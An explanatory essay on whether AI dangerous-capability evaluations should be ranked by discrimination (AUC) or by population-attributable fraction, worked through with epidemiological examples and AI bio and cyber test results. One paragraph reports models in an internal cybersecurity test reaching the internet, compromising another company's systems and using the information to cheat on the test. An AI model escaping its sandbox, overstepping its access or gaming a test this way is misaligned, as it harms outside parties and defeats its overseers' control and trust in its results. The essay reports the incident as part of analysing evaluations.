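# Should dangerous-capability evaluations of AI be ranked by how well they sort models or by the harm they account for?

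## What do AUC, attributable fractions and dangerous-capability evaluations measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and a few government institutes run their own. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and which dangers to study next.

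No one has the resources to test for every danger and guard against all of them equally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the developer's tests of the two models for risks involving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and online influence campaigns. Public testers face a similar list with much less money. The American institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If such an institute can build only one more test this year, it has to choose, for example, between a test about viruses and one about hacking.

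Dangerous-capability evaluations could be ranked by discrimination or by population impact. Discrimination is how well a score separates cases from non-cases, or stronger models from weaker ones. Its usual measure is concordance, better known as the AUC. Population impact is how much of the harm in the world would not occur without the capability. Its usual measure is the population-attributable fraction (PAF), or the same quantity as an absolute number of deaths, cases or dollars. Both measures come from medical statistics. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities, describes the purpose of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a harm is, so that people can prioritise. That sounds like population impact, but the evaluations mostly produce scores for models.

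### What the tests give a model, and what they score

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates dangerous capability from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intend. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if a criminal uses it. A dangerous-capability evaluation should measure what a particular actor could accomplish with the model but not with existing tools.

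In biology, most of the tests resemble exams. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the model reads a question followed by four to ten statements and has to select all the correct ones. The score is the percentage of questions for which the model selects exactly the right statements. Random selection would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen. Human experts score far below 100% on questions of this sort. On a related test about human pathogens, 31% is above the median for expert biologists, who answered questions matched to their own specialities, according to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

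*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides a larger set of such tests into tests of knowledge, including the tacit knowledge that matters in laboratory work, and tests of experimental design. It adds that the set does not cover every capability that could help someone in the real world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that accuracy on written tasks may not predict whether anyone could carry out the work in a wet laboratory.

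Cybersecurity tests come closer to the real activity, because a model can attack a computer directly. AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and tries to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The score is the average step it reaches. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average. The most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, an older model whose files anyone can download, reached 11. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

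AISI also scores models on shorter hacking tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A test result may therefore be a percentage of questions, a number of steps or a length of time, but none of these is a probability that somebody gets hurt.

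### AUC and PAF on one population

The medical measures are easiest to understand with an invented population of 1,000 people followed for a year. Of these, 300 have some exposure, the factor whose effect on harm is in question, and each has a 10% risk of falling ill. The other 700 each have a 1% risk. In this example, exactly those percentages of each group fall ill.

| | People | Risk | Cases | Non-cases |
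|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |
| Unexposed | 700 | 1% | 7 | 693 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.7% | 37 | 963 |

The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 10.

Concordance works through pairs. Take one of the 37 people who fell ill and one of the 963 who did not, and check which of them had the higher score beforehand. The share of such pairs in which the case has the higher score is the concordance. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe it as the probability of correctly telling a random person with the disease from a random person without it. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Ties count half, a rule that *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* writes into the formula:

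AUC = (1 / PN) × the sum of H over all pairs,

where P is the number of cases, N is the number of non-cases, and H is 1 if the case has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the invented population the only score is whether someone has the exposure, which leaves a lot of ties.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Case exposed, non-case unexposed | 30 × 693 = 20,790 | 1 |
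| Both exposed, or both unexposed | 8,100 + 4,851 = 12,951 | ½ |
| Case unexposed, non-case exposed | 7 × 270 = 1,890 | 0 |

The credits add up to 27,265.5 out of 35,631 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.77. When the outcome is a yes or no, this number is also called the C-index or c statistic. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of cases that a cut-off catches against the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. The only useful cut-off here is to flag everyone with the exposure, which catches 81% of the cases and wrongly flags 28% of the non-cases.

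The PAF needs no pairs. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, define it as (O − E) / O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected with no exposure. Without the exposure all 1,000 people would have a 1% risk, which makes 10 cases. The PAF is therefore (37 − 10) / 37, or 73%. The same answer comes from the relative risk RR and the exposed share of the population p, by a formula that Morton Levin introduced for smoking and lung cancer:

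PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)) = 2.7 / 3.7 = 73%.

A cause can thus have a large PAF because it is powerful, because it is common, or through some mixture of the two.

The difference O − E is the attributable burden, which here is 27 cases a year. Mansournia and Altman cite Richard Doll's estimate that England and Wales would have had 1,875 lung cancer deaths in 1950 had nobody smoked, compared with the 11,189 observed. That is a PAF of 83% and a burden of 9,314 deaths. Both numbers are worth keeping because a high fraction of a rare harm may be less important than a modest fraction of a common one. If every risk in the invented population were ten times smaller, the PAF would still be 73%, but the burden would fall from 27 cases a year to 2.7.

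Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A doctor who told each exposed person "10%" and each unexposed person "1%" would be perfectly calibrated here. If a misprint divided both figures by 100, the forecasts would add up to 0.37 cases instead of 37, but the AUC would still be 0.77 because the order of the scores would be the same. Van Calster and colleagues make this point with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new figures would not recommend advanced surgery to anyone, however likely she was to have cancer.

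This happens with scores that doctors have had available. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two scores for predicting heart disease over ten years, validated on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

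### Prediction and cause

The AUC is about who will be a case, and the PAF is about how many cases there would be without the cause. The AUC does not require a cause, because anything associated with the disease can sort people, including its consequences.

If the "exposure" of the 300 people were a recent visit to a heart specialist and the illness were a heart attack, all the figures in the table could stay the same. The AUC would still be 0.77, and a hospital could sensibly use the visits to find people at risk. But Levin's formula would give 73%, implying that cancelling the appointments would prevent 27 heart attacks. If the visits neither cause nor prevent heart attacks, the true PAF is zero. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* uses the risk of heart disease "attributable to doctor visits" as an example of the nonsense that results from defining the PAF without causation.

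Nobody observes E. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* explains this using two potential outcomes for each person, one with the exposure and one without. Only one of them happens, so researchers have to estimate the other from people who may also differ in other ways. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which 45% of people have high blood pressure. These people are also less likely to exercise, and lack of exercise also causes disease. The overall risk is 15% and would be 12% without high blood pressure, so the PAF is 20%. A naive comparison of people with and without high blood pressure gives a relative risk of 1.83, while the causal relative risk is 1.5. Using 1.83 would give a PAF of 27%.

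Even a correct PAF measures only how much disease would disappear if the risk of the exposed suddenly fell to that of the unexposed and nothing else changed (Levine, 2006, *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*). Avoidable harm, the amount that a specific and feasible measure would prevent, can be much smaller.

### Models, attackers and harmful events

In the medical examples, the AUC measures how well 1,000 people are sorted, and the PAF measures a share of the cases among those same people. A dangerous-capability evaluation sorts models. Its ranking of Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the American models contains no data on people or crimes. The nearest medical parallel would be a ranking of cigarette brands by tar content. Such a ranking is useful, but estimating deaths also requires knowing who smokes which brand, how much, and what they would smoke otherwise.

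We need to distinguish three units: models, would-be attackers, and harmful events. A model has a test score, while a would-be attacker has skills, money, equipment and perhaps access to the model. Uplift is how much that access helps the person compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Song and colleagues describe studies that estimate it by comparing people with and without an AI system. Uplift varies between people even when the model is the same. A model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, as CSIS notes, so its uplift for a novice is quite different from its uplift for a state that already has them. Anthropic's biological threshold CB-1 also refers to a kind of person, someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help such a person make a known weapon.

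An AUC calculated over people can be mistaken for one calculated over models. Suppose the 1,000 people in the invented population are now would-be attackers. The 300 with access to a capable model succeed 10% of the time, and the 700 without access succeed 1% of the time. If each success is one harmful event, and access is the only relevant difference between the groups, the PAF is again 73% and the AUC is again 0.77. This AUC measures how well access separates attackers who succeed from those who fail. It does not measure how well a virology exam or a simulated network sorts models. That would be a separate concordance, calculated over pairs of models, and it could be 0.6 or 1 without changing what happened to any of the attackers.

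The assumption about access is also a large one. People who get round a model's safeguards may be more determined or more skilled than the rest, so some of their 30 successes might have happened anyway. Skill may confound this estimate, as exercise did in the blood-pressure example.

Harmful events need to be counted separately from attackers because one attacker can cause many events, and the events differ enormously in size. An estimate of expected harm therefore needs the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. A capability test bears most directly on the chance of success. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, 55% more than GLM-5.2's 11, but criminals using Kimi K3 would not necessarily pull off 55% more break-ins. The extra steps might make no difference against a company with a competent security team, or they might turn thousands of failed attacks into successful ones.

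Sometimes the model is itself the attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had found a way onto the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats this as a case of both dangerous capability and misalignment. No human attacker needed uplift, but the incident was still one harmful event, and no one could have identified the victim or the amount of harm from the models' scores on the test.

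## How can AUC and PAF rank the same causes in opposite orders?

In the invented population of 1,000 people, the exposure had a PAF of 73% and an AUC of 0.77, so it looked important by both measures. That agreement depends on how many people have the exposure. An exposure can sort people only if some of them lack it, but the share of cases it accounts for keeps growing as it becomes more common. A cause that nearly everyone shares can therefore rank first by PAF and near the bottom by AUC. For a yes-or-no exposure, a short formula gives the exact relationship between PAF and AUC.

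### Two formulas for the PAF

Levin's formula, PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)), covers the whole population. The term p(RR − 1), which is 2.7 in the invented population, is the number of extra cases for each case that would have occurred anyway.

Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure*, discusses a formula that starts from the cases instead:

PAF = share of cases with the exposure × (RR − 1) / RR.

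Hanley, in *A heuristic approach to the formulas for population attributable fraction*, explains the PAF as a fraction of a fraction. Of the 37 cases in the invented population, 7 were unexposed, so the exposure cannot have caused them. With a relative risk of 10, one in ten of the other 30 would have happened anyway and nine in ten are extra. The PAF is therefore 30/37 × 9/10, which is 73% again.

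The formulas agree here because the two groups differ only in the exposure. When the groups differ in other ways, Levin's formula can give the wrong PAF even if researchers have corrected the relative risk. In the blood-pressure example from Ferguson and colleagues, Levin's formula gives 18.4% with the correct causal relative risk of 1.5, but the true PAF is 20%.

Levin's formula falls short because it assumes that people with high blood pressure would otherwise have average risk. Fewer of them exercise, so they would have more disease than average even with normal blood pressure. A 50% increase on that higher risk produces more cases than the formula gives. Miettinen's formula uses the share of cases who have high blood pressure, 60%, which already reflects their lack of exercise. The result is 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%.

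So Miettinen's formula gives the correct PAF despite confounding if it uses the right relative risk. Ferguson and colleagues also change their example so that high blood pressure triples the risk for inactive people but multiplies it by only 1.5 for active people. The causal relative risk for the whole population is then 2, which gives a PAF of 34.6%. The correct PAF is 38.5%, which comes from using the relative risk among people with high blood pressure, 2.25.

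Levin's formula remains common partly because it is easier to find out how common an exposure is in a country than how common it is among the cases. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the Global Burden of Disease project uses the formula. Hanley says it is a common mistake to combine an adjusted relative risk with the exposure's prevalence in the whole population.

### From the PAF to the AUC

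The derivation that follows starts from the definitions and does not come from a published source. It needs four quantities:

- p, the share of the population with the exposure
- w, the overall risk
- c, the share of cases with the exposure
- f, the share of non-cases with the exposure

If the exposure is used as a test for the disease, c is the test's sensitivity, the share of cases it flags, and 1 − f is its specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag.

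A yes-or-no exposure puts only one point on the ROC curve between the two corners. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual practice of joining the points with straight lines. The area under those lines is (1 + c − f) / 2, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The rest is algebra:

1. Without the exposure, everyone would have the risk that unexposed people have now, r. By definition PAF = (w − r) / w, so r / w = 1 − PAF.
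2. Unexposed people make up 1 − p of the population, so their share of the cases is (1 − p) × r / w. In symbols, 1 − c = (1 − p)(1 − PAF), which rearranges to c − p = PAF(1 − p).
3. The population consists of cases and non-cases, so p = wc + (1 − w)f. This rearranges to c − f = (c − p) / (1 − w).
4. Putting these together gives

AUC = 1/2 + PAF(1 − p) / (2(1 − w)).

For the invented population, this is 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.7 / (2 × 0.963) = 0.77, the same answer as counting all 35,631 pairs.

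Causes of one disease in one population share the same w, so ranking them by AUC is the same as ranking them by PAF × (1 − p), where 1 − p is the share of people without the exposure. Suppose one cause has a PAF of 60% and affects 80% of people, and another has a PAF of 30% and affects 10%. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the second cause has the higher AUC even though its PAF is half as large.

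When AUC and PAF disagree about a cause of a rare outcome, it is usually because the PAF is high and the AUC is low. If a disease affects 1% of people and a single yes-or-no exposure has an AUC of 0.9, the formula gives a PAF of at least 79%. But a PAF that high can also occur with an AUC barely above 0.5. For a rare outcome, then, a low AUC is much weaker evidence that a cause is unimportant than a high AUC is that it is important.

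Even that inference assumes the exposure is a cause. The PAF in the formula is the crude one, calculated from an unadjusted comparison of people with and without the exposure. In the blood-pressure example, the crude PAF is 27%, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.59. The AUC would still be 0.59 if confounding explained the whole association and the true PAF were zero.

### When almost everyone has the exposure

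If the exposure spreads from 300 people to 900 and the risks stay at 10% and 1%, there are 90 cases among the exposed and one among the other 100 people. Without the exposure there would still be only 10 cases, so the PAF is (91 − 10) / 91, or 89%. Used as a test, the exposure now catches 99% of the cases, but the AUC falls to 0.55 because it also flags 810 of the 909 people who stay well.

| People with the exposure, per 1,000 | Cases | Attributable cases | PAF | AUC |
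|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 8% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 19 | 9 | 47% | 0.72 |
| 300 | 37 | 27 | 73% | 0.77 |
| 500 | 55 | 45 | 82% | 0.72 |
| 900 | 91 | 81 | 89% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.50 |

With these risks, both measures rise until about a quarter of people have the exposure. After that, the PAF keeps rising and the AUC falls. The AUC is almost the same whether 10 or 900 people have the exposure, although the exposure accounts for 90 times as many cases when 900 have it. When all 1,000 people have it, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5, whatever the PAF.

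If the 1,000 people are would-be attackers and the exposure is access to a capable AI model, wider access triples the attributable attacks from 27 to 81. Over the same period, access becomes almost useless for telling successful attackers from unsuccessful ones. (A capability test on which nearly all models score near the top has a similar problem, but there the pairs are models.)

Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, gives a more general version of this result that covers predicted risks of any value. Stern derives the AUC from the distribution of risk in the population and finds that the AUC increases with the spread of that distribution. If everyone has the same risk, the AUC is 0.5, however high that risk is.

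Epidemiologists already knew other forms of this problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, warned that if everyone in a population has the same exposure, the standard studies, which compare sick people with healthy people or follow people with different exposures over time, will fail to detect its effect. They can find only the characteristics that make some people more susceptible than others.

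Pearce (2010) illustrates this in *Epidemiology in a changing world* with an imaginary population of 10,000, in which 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get lung cancer. When the share of people who smoke rises from 50% to 90%, smoking's PAF rises from 82% to 89%, but the share of the variation in lung cancer that smoking explains falls from 8.4% to 2.0%. Calculated from Pearce's counts, the AUC would fall from 0.73 to 0.55.

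Rose separated the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. Pearce replies that where everyone smokes, smoking still causes individual cases of lung cancer as well as the high rate, but doesn't explain why one smoker gets the disease and another does not. Pearce's account fits the arithmetic better, because in the last row of the table the exposure doesn't distinguish the people who fell ill from those who stayed well, yet 90 of the 100 who fell ill would have stayed well without it.

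Pearce's most extreme example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that requires both a particular gene and a diet high in phenylalanine. In his simplified account, removing either would prevent every case, so both have a PAF of 100%. Almost everyone eats such a diet and very few people have the gene, so the gene has an AUC close to 1 and the diet an AUC close to 0.5. Pearce then imagines a planet where everyone has the gene but diets vary. The AUCs would be swapped there, but both PAFs would still be 100%. On Earth, the treatment is to change the diet, even though diet barely predicts who will fall ill.

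The same contrast appears, less neatly, in a study of British civil servants described in Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease*. Smokers accounted for 95% of the lung cancer deaths, but age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. The PAF is lower than 95%, since some of those smokers would have developed the disease anyway. With a relative risk of 10, Miettinen's formula would put it at about 86%.

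### Strong rare causes and weak common ones

We can check the formula against *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* (Li, Blount and colleagues, 2014), which calculates the PAF, sensitivity and specificity of hypothetical yes-or-no markers for a disease that affects 1% of people. It describes each marker's strength by its odds ratio, which is the odds of disease with the marker divided by the odds without it. The odds are risk / (1 − risk). For a disease this rare, the odds ratio is usually close to the relative risk.

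Li and colleagues do not give AUCs for these markers, but the average of sensitivity and specificity supplies them.

| Odds ratio | Share of people with the marker | Sensitivity | Specificity | PAF | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8.5% | 99.1% | 7.6% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 30% | 80.7% | 70.5% | 72% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 70% | 95.8% | 30.3% | 86% | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1% | 27.1% | 99.3% | 26% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 70% | 82.3% | 30.1% | 41% | 0.56 |

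Calculating the AUC from the PAF, with w = 0.01, gives the same figures to two decimal places in all five rows. Among the markers with an odds ratio of 10, the one found in 70% of people has the highest PAF, and the one found in 30% has the highest AUC.

In the last two rows, the marker that multiplies the odds of disease by 50 has a higher AUC than the one that doubles them, and it would normally attract far more attention. But if both markers are causes, the weaker one accounts for 41% of the disease and the stronger one for 26%, because the weaker one is 70 times as common.

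Li and colleagues also give an example from genetics. About 51% of people have the GSTM1 null variant, which is associated with bladder cancer at an odds ratio of 1.9. As a test for the cancer, the variant would have a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 50%, so it would miss a third of cases and flag half of the people without the cancer. Its AUC is 0.58 and its PAF is 31%. If the association is causal, a hypothetical drug that blocked the variant's effect would prevent at most 31% of bladder cancers, assuming it was perfectly effective and harmless.

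They contrast this with a genetic marker for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. About 9% of people have the marker, and its odds ratio is around 3. Its sensitivity is 23% and its specificity is 91%, which gives an AUC of 0.57, almost the same as GSTM1's. But its PAF is 15%, about half of GSTM1's.

An exposure with several levels can show the same pattern. Miettinen illustrates his method with a study of coffee and heart attacks that had 440 cases and 12,319 controls. After adjustment for age, sex and previous heart attacks, the relative risk was 1.63 for people who drank one to five cups a day and 2.19 for those who drank more. These figures gave a PAF of 35%. Comparing each case with each control in his data, with more coffee as the higher score, gives an AUC of only 0.55. Most cases and most controls drank coffee, so drinking it did little to distinguish them. Miettinen added that if other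 confounding remained, the 35% would be related to coffee but not attributable to it.

### Why neither number gives the amount of harm

The AUC and the PAF are both proportions, so they can stay nearly the same when the number of victims changes greatly. If every risk in the original population were ten times smaller, the attributable burden would fall by nine-tenths, but the PAF would stay at 73% and the AUC would fall only from 0.765 to 0.756.

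The AUC can fall as the amount of disease rises. Stern compares two populations, one with individual risks spread evenly between 0 and 2% and the other with risks spread evenly between 49% and 51%. The AUC is 0.668 in the first and 0.507 in the second, although the second has 50 times as many cases per person. The AUC is lower in the second because a two-point spread is trivial relative to an average risk of 50%, but large relative to an average of 1%.

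Researchers multiply a PAF by the total burden of a disease to get the attributable burden, as *Global burden of disease due to smokeless tobacco consumption in adults* does for each disease and country. The total can matter more than the fraction. Suppose that access to AI accounted for 80% of a rare crime that costs $10 million a year, and for 2% of a kind of fraud that costs $10 billion a year. The attributable burden would be $8 million for the crime and $200 million for the fraud, which is 25 times as much even though the fraud's PAF is one-fortieth as large.

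That comparison works because both harms are measured in dollars. The smokeless-tobacco study measures burden in deaths and in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Comparing AI-assisted fraud with an AI-assisted epidemic would also require judging how much money is equivalent to a death.

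## What did epidemiologists find when they compared the two measures?

Heart disease is a better test of the AUC and the PAF than an invented population, because researchers have recorded its main risk factors in large groups for decades and doctors can treat several of them. Pencina, Navar and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Importance of Major Risk Factors for Coronary Heart Disease*, calculated both measures for the same people and estimated how many cases treatment would prevent.

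The researchers pooled data from four American studies, with 22,626 participants aged 45 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease when follow-up began. Their ten-year risk of developing coronary heart disease, counting angina as well as heart attacks, was 10.7%. The researchers measured discrimination with a version of the C-index for people followed over time, in which someone who fell ill later can also count as the non-case when paired with someone who fell ill earlier.

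### Small gains in prediction, large shares of disease

The full model contained age, sex, race, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking, and had a C-index of 0.734. Age, sex and race accounted for 63% to 80% of its performance, depending on the statistic. General capability may have a similar role in tests of AI models. Adding blood pressure to a model with all the other factors raised the C-index from 0.721 to 0.734, a gain of 0.013. No other modifiable factor added more, and the smallest gain was 0.004.

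The PAFs give a very different impression. Systolic blood pressure (the upper number) of 130 mm Hg or more accounted for 28% of cases, and raised cholesterol for 17%. Diabetes and smoking each accounted for just under 10%. Smoking doubled a person's risk, but its PAF of 9.8% implies, by Levin's formula, that only about a tenth of participants smoked. Around half had raised blood pressure.

Blood pressure ranked first among the modifiable factors on both measures, so the study does not show the rankings reversing within that group. The factors seemed to matter more when judged by the harm they account for, because more than a quarter of all heart disease looks large, while a gain of 0.013 in prediction looks negligible. The order does reverse if age is included, because age is an excellent predictor but treatment cannot reduce it.

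The gain of 0.013 also understates how well blood pressure predicts. Blood pressure alone achieved more than half of the full model's performance, but it tends to rise with age, so a model that includes age already has some of the same information. Pencina and colleagues consider the gain from adding a factor last suitable for judging a new blood test or genetic marker, where the question is whether it improves on what doctors already know. They argue that this measure can hide a large benefit when the factor is an established and treatable cause.

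They estimated that benefit from clinical trials, in which every 10 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure cut the risk by 21%. Bringing everyone below 130 mm Hg would lower the ten-year risk from 10.7% to 7.0%, preventing one case for every 27 people. Cutting LDL cholesterol by 30% instead would lower the risk to 8.0%, preventing one case for every 37.

A fall from 10.7% to 7.0% would prevent 35% of the cases, but the PAF for blood pressure of 130 or more is only 28%. These figures conflict, because lowering blood pressure can't prevent more disease than high blood pressure causes. The PAF comes from comparing people within the four studies, while the treatment estimate applies the effects seen in trials. The treatment estimate also assumes that everyone reaches the target, and it ignores side effects and people who stop taking their pills. Neither percentage is precise, but both are far larger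 than most people would guess from a gain of 0.013.

The results by age are more striking. Here the reductions in risk appear as cases prevented over ten years.

| Age at the start | C-index of the full model | Cases prevented per 1,000 people by lowering blood pressure | Cases prevented per 1,000 people by lowering cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–54 | 0.75 | 11 | 11 |
| 55–64 | 0.72 | 23 | 20 |
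| 65–74 | 0.66 | 54 | 37 |
| 75–84 | 0.62 | 103 | 59 |

The model was worst at sorting people in the oldest group, who had the most to gain from prevention. Nearly a quarter of them could expect heart disease within ten years, so even a modest proportional reduction would prevent many cases. The PAFs also generally fell with age, so ranking the age groups by PAF would have underrated the benefit to the oldest group in much the same way as ranking them by C-index.

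The drug companies Regeneron and Sanofi funded the study and employed three of its authors, although the academic authors designed and interpreted the analyses. Some of the data come from the 1990s, and treatment has changed since, which could alter the individual percentages. But it would hardly explain why a factor can add so little to prediction and account for so much disease. Any common cause of moderate strength should show the same pattern, according to the arithmetic in the previous section.

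### The PAF depends on the cut-off

Blood pressure has no natural boundary between exposed and unexposed people, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. For the same participants and heart attacks, Pencina and colleagues calculated a PAF of 29.9% with a cut-off of 125 mm Hg and 21.8% with a cut-off of 142 mm Hg. The lower cut-off puts more people in the exposed group and compares them with a healthier group, which raises the share of disease attributed to blood pressure.

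The PAF could change fourfold across the cut-offs the epidemiologists tried. The PAF for blood pressure was less than twice the PAF for cholesterol, so defining one strictly and the other loosely could reverse their order. The C-index doesn't have this problem, because it can use the full range of blood pressures. A PAF for access to "capable" AI models would have a severe version of the problem, since it would depend on which models counted as capable.

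### Behrens's objection to the c-index

Behrens (2013), in *Assessing the public health relevance of a risk factor*, had already criticised several prominent papers, on topics such as body-mass index and blood lipids, for using the c-index to judge how much a risk factor matters to public health. The criticism rests mostly on a calculation. Suppose a factor raises the risk of a disease by half, which is common in epidemiology, and fewer than 10% of people without the factor get the disease. If 20% of the population has the factor, it accounts for 9% of cases, but its c-index cannot exceed 0.55. If 50% has it, it accounts for 20% of cases, and its c-index cannot exceed 0.56.

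A researcher who considered 0.56 a poor score would discard a factor responsible for a fifth of the disease. The formula from the previous section gives a more extreme example. If half the population has a factor and the disease is rare, the AUC cannot be much above 0.75 even if the factor causes every case, because about half of the people who stay well also have it.

Behrens recommends looking at the PAF together with the relative risk and how common the disease is, rather than replacing the c-index with the PAF alone. Behrens also assumes that the factor causes the disease, and doesn't discuss the cost of acting on it, which is the main subject of the opposing case.

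### Many people at small risk

Rose described the underlying pattern in 1981 and called it the "prevention paradox": a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. His 1985 paper uses figures on Down's syndrome to show why.

| Mother's age | Share of births with Down's syndrome | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 51% | 78% | 0.7 |
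| 30–34 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 16% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 11% | 0.95% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 2% | 0.05% | 34.6 |

Mothers of 45 and over had about 50 times the risk of mothers under 30, but they had only 2% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had half of them because there were so many young mothers. In these figures, the mother's age has an AUC of about 0.65 for distinguishing affected births from unaffected ones. Screening only women of 40 and over would use tests efficiently, since it would find 13% of the cases among 1% of the births, but it would miss the other 87% of cases.

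The example is about where cases occur, and nobody could prevent half of them by changing something about mothers under 30. Rose's example of prevention was heart disease. In a British project, 2% of the men had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors. Over five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men. Although this was the highest-risk group anyone could identify, 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men. By contrast, he calculated from the Framingham study that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would reduce the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

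The distribution of risk determines whether the many people at small risk produce more cases than the few at high risk. Rose thought they often do, but not always. When he was writing, doctors often chose patients for treatment by a single measurement, such as cholesterol. Today they usually combine several factors into one estimate of risk, so more of the future cases fall in the high-risk group.

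### The case against the attributable fraction

The epidemiologist Juan Merlo, of Lund University, thinks by contrast that his field pays too much attention to average effects and attributable fractions and far too little to discrimination. In *The tyranny of the averages and the indiscriminate use of risk factors* (2014), Merlo, Wagner and colleagues studied coronary heart disease in 6,103 people from Malmö. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.68. Blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking together added 0.07, and a set of newer blood markers added another 0.01.

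These numbers are similar to the American ones, but the two teams drew nearly opposite conclusions. Pencina and colleagues concluded that gains in prediction are a bad guide to what prevention can achieve, while Merlo and colleagues concluded that the PAF is misleading for planning prevention.

Their example uses a risk score with different cut-offs. A cut-off that put 90% of people in the "exposed" group had a PAF of 93%, but that group also included 90% of the people who stayed free of heart disease. Its AUC would be about 0.55. Planners who saw only the PAF might think they had identified the people who needed treatment, when they had selected nearly everybody. The warning is fair, but a risk score is a less than ideal example because it is not a cause, so its PAF does not correspond to anything a doctor or a government could remove.

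Merlo, Mulinari and colleagues (2017) developed the argument in a longer paper with almost the same title. The blog post *If you've designed a cockpit to fit the average pilot* quotes much of its discussion. In the Malmö data, LDL cholesterol had an AUC of 0.58. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the people who stayed well would catch only 7% of those who went on to have a heart attack or similar event. Most people with a raised level of a risk factor like this will never have the disease. If doctors treat them all, many will pay for drugs and risk side effects for no benefit, and some will start to think of themselves as ill. Merlo and his co-authors also worry that public campaigns may stigmatize a whole group by blaming it for its bad average.

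They accept advising most people to stop smoking or take more exercise, because such advice is usually safe, even though many of those people would have stayed well without it. They object to mass prevention with drugs. Their main target is the "polypill", a single pill containing several drugs, which Nicholas Wald and Malcolm Law proposed in 2003 for use on a very large scale.

Wald had defended factors such as cholesterol by saying that a strong cause can still be a poor screening test. Merlo and his co-authors reject this distinction. They suspect that a factor's average effect conceals large differences between people, with some responding strongly, some being resilient, and a few perhaps even benefiting. On this view, a factor discriminates poorly because researchers don't understand the causes well enough to know who will fall ill.

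*Does Maternal Country of Birth Matter for Understanding Offspring's Birthweight?*, a Swedish study, presents a milder version of this view. It treats average effects as relevant to questions of cause and recommends reporting discrimination alongside them. Hardly anyone would object to that, but there is disagreement about whether poor discrimination is a reason against acting on a cause.

### Chance and the number of cases

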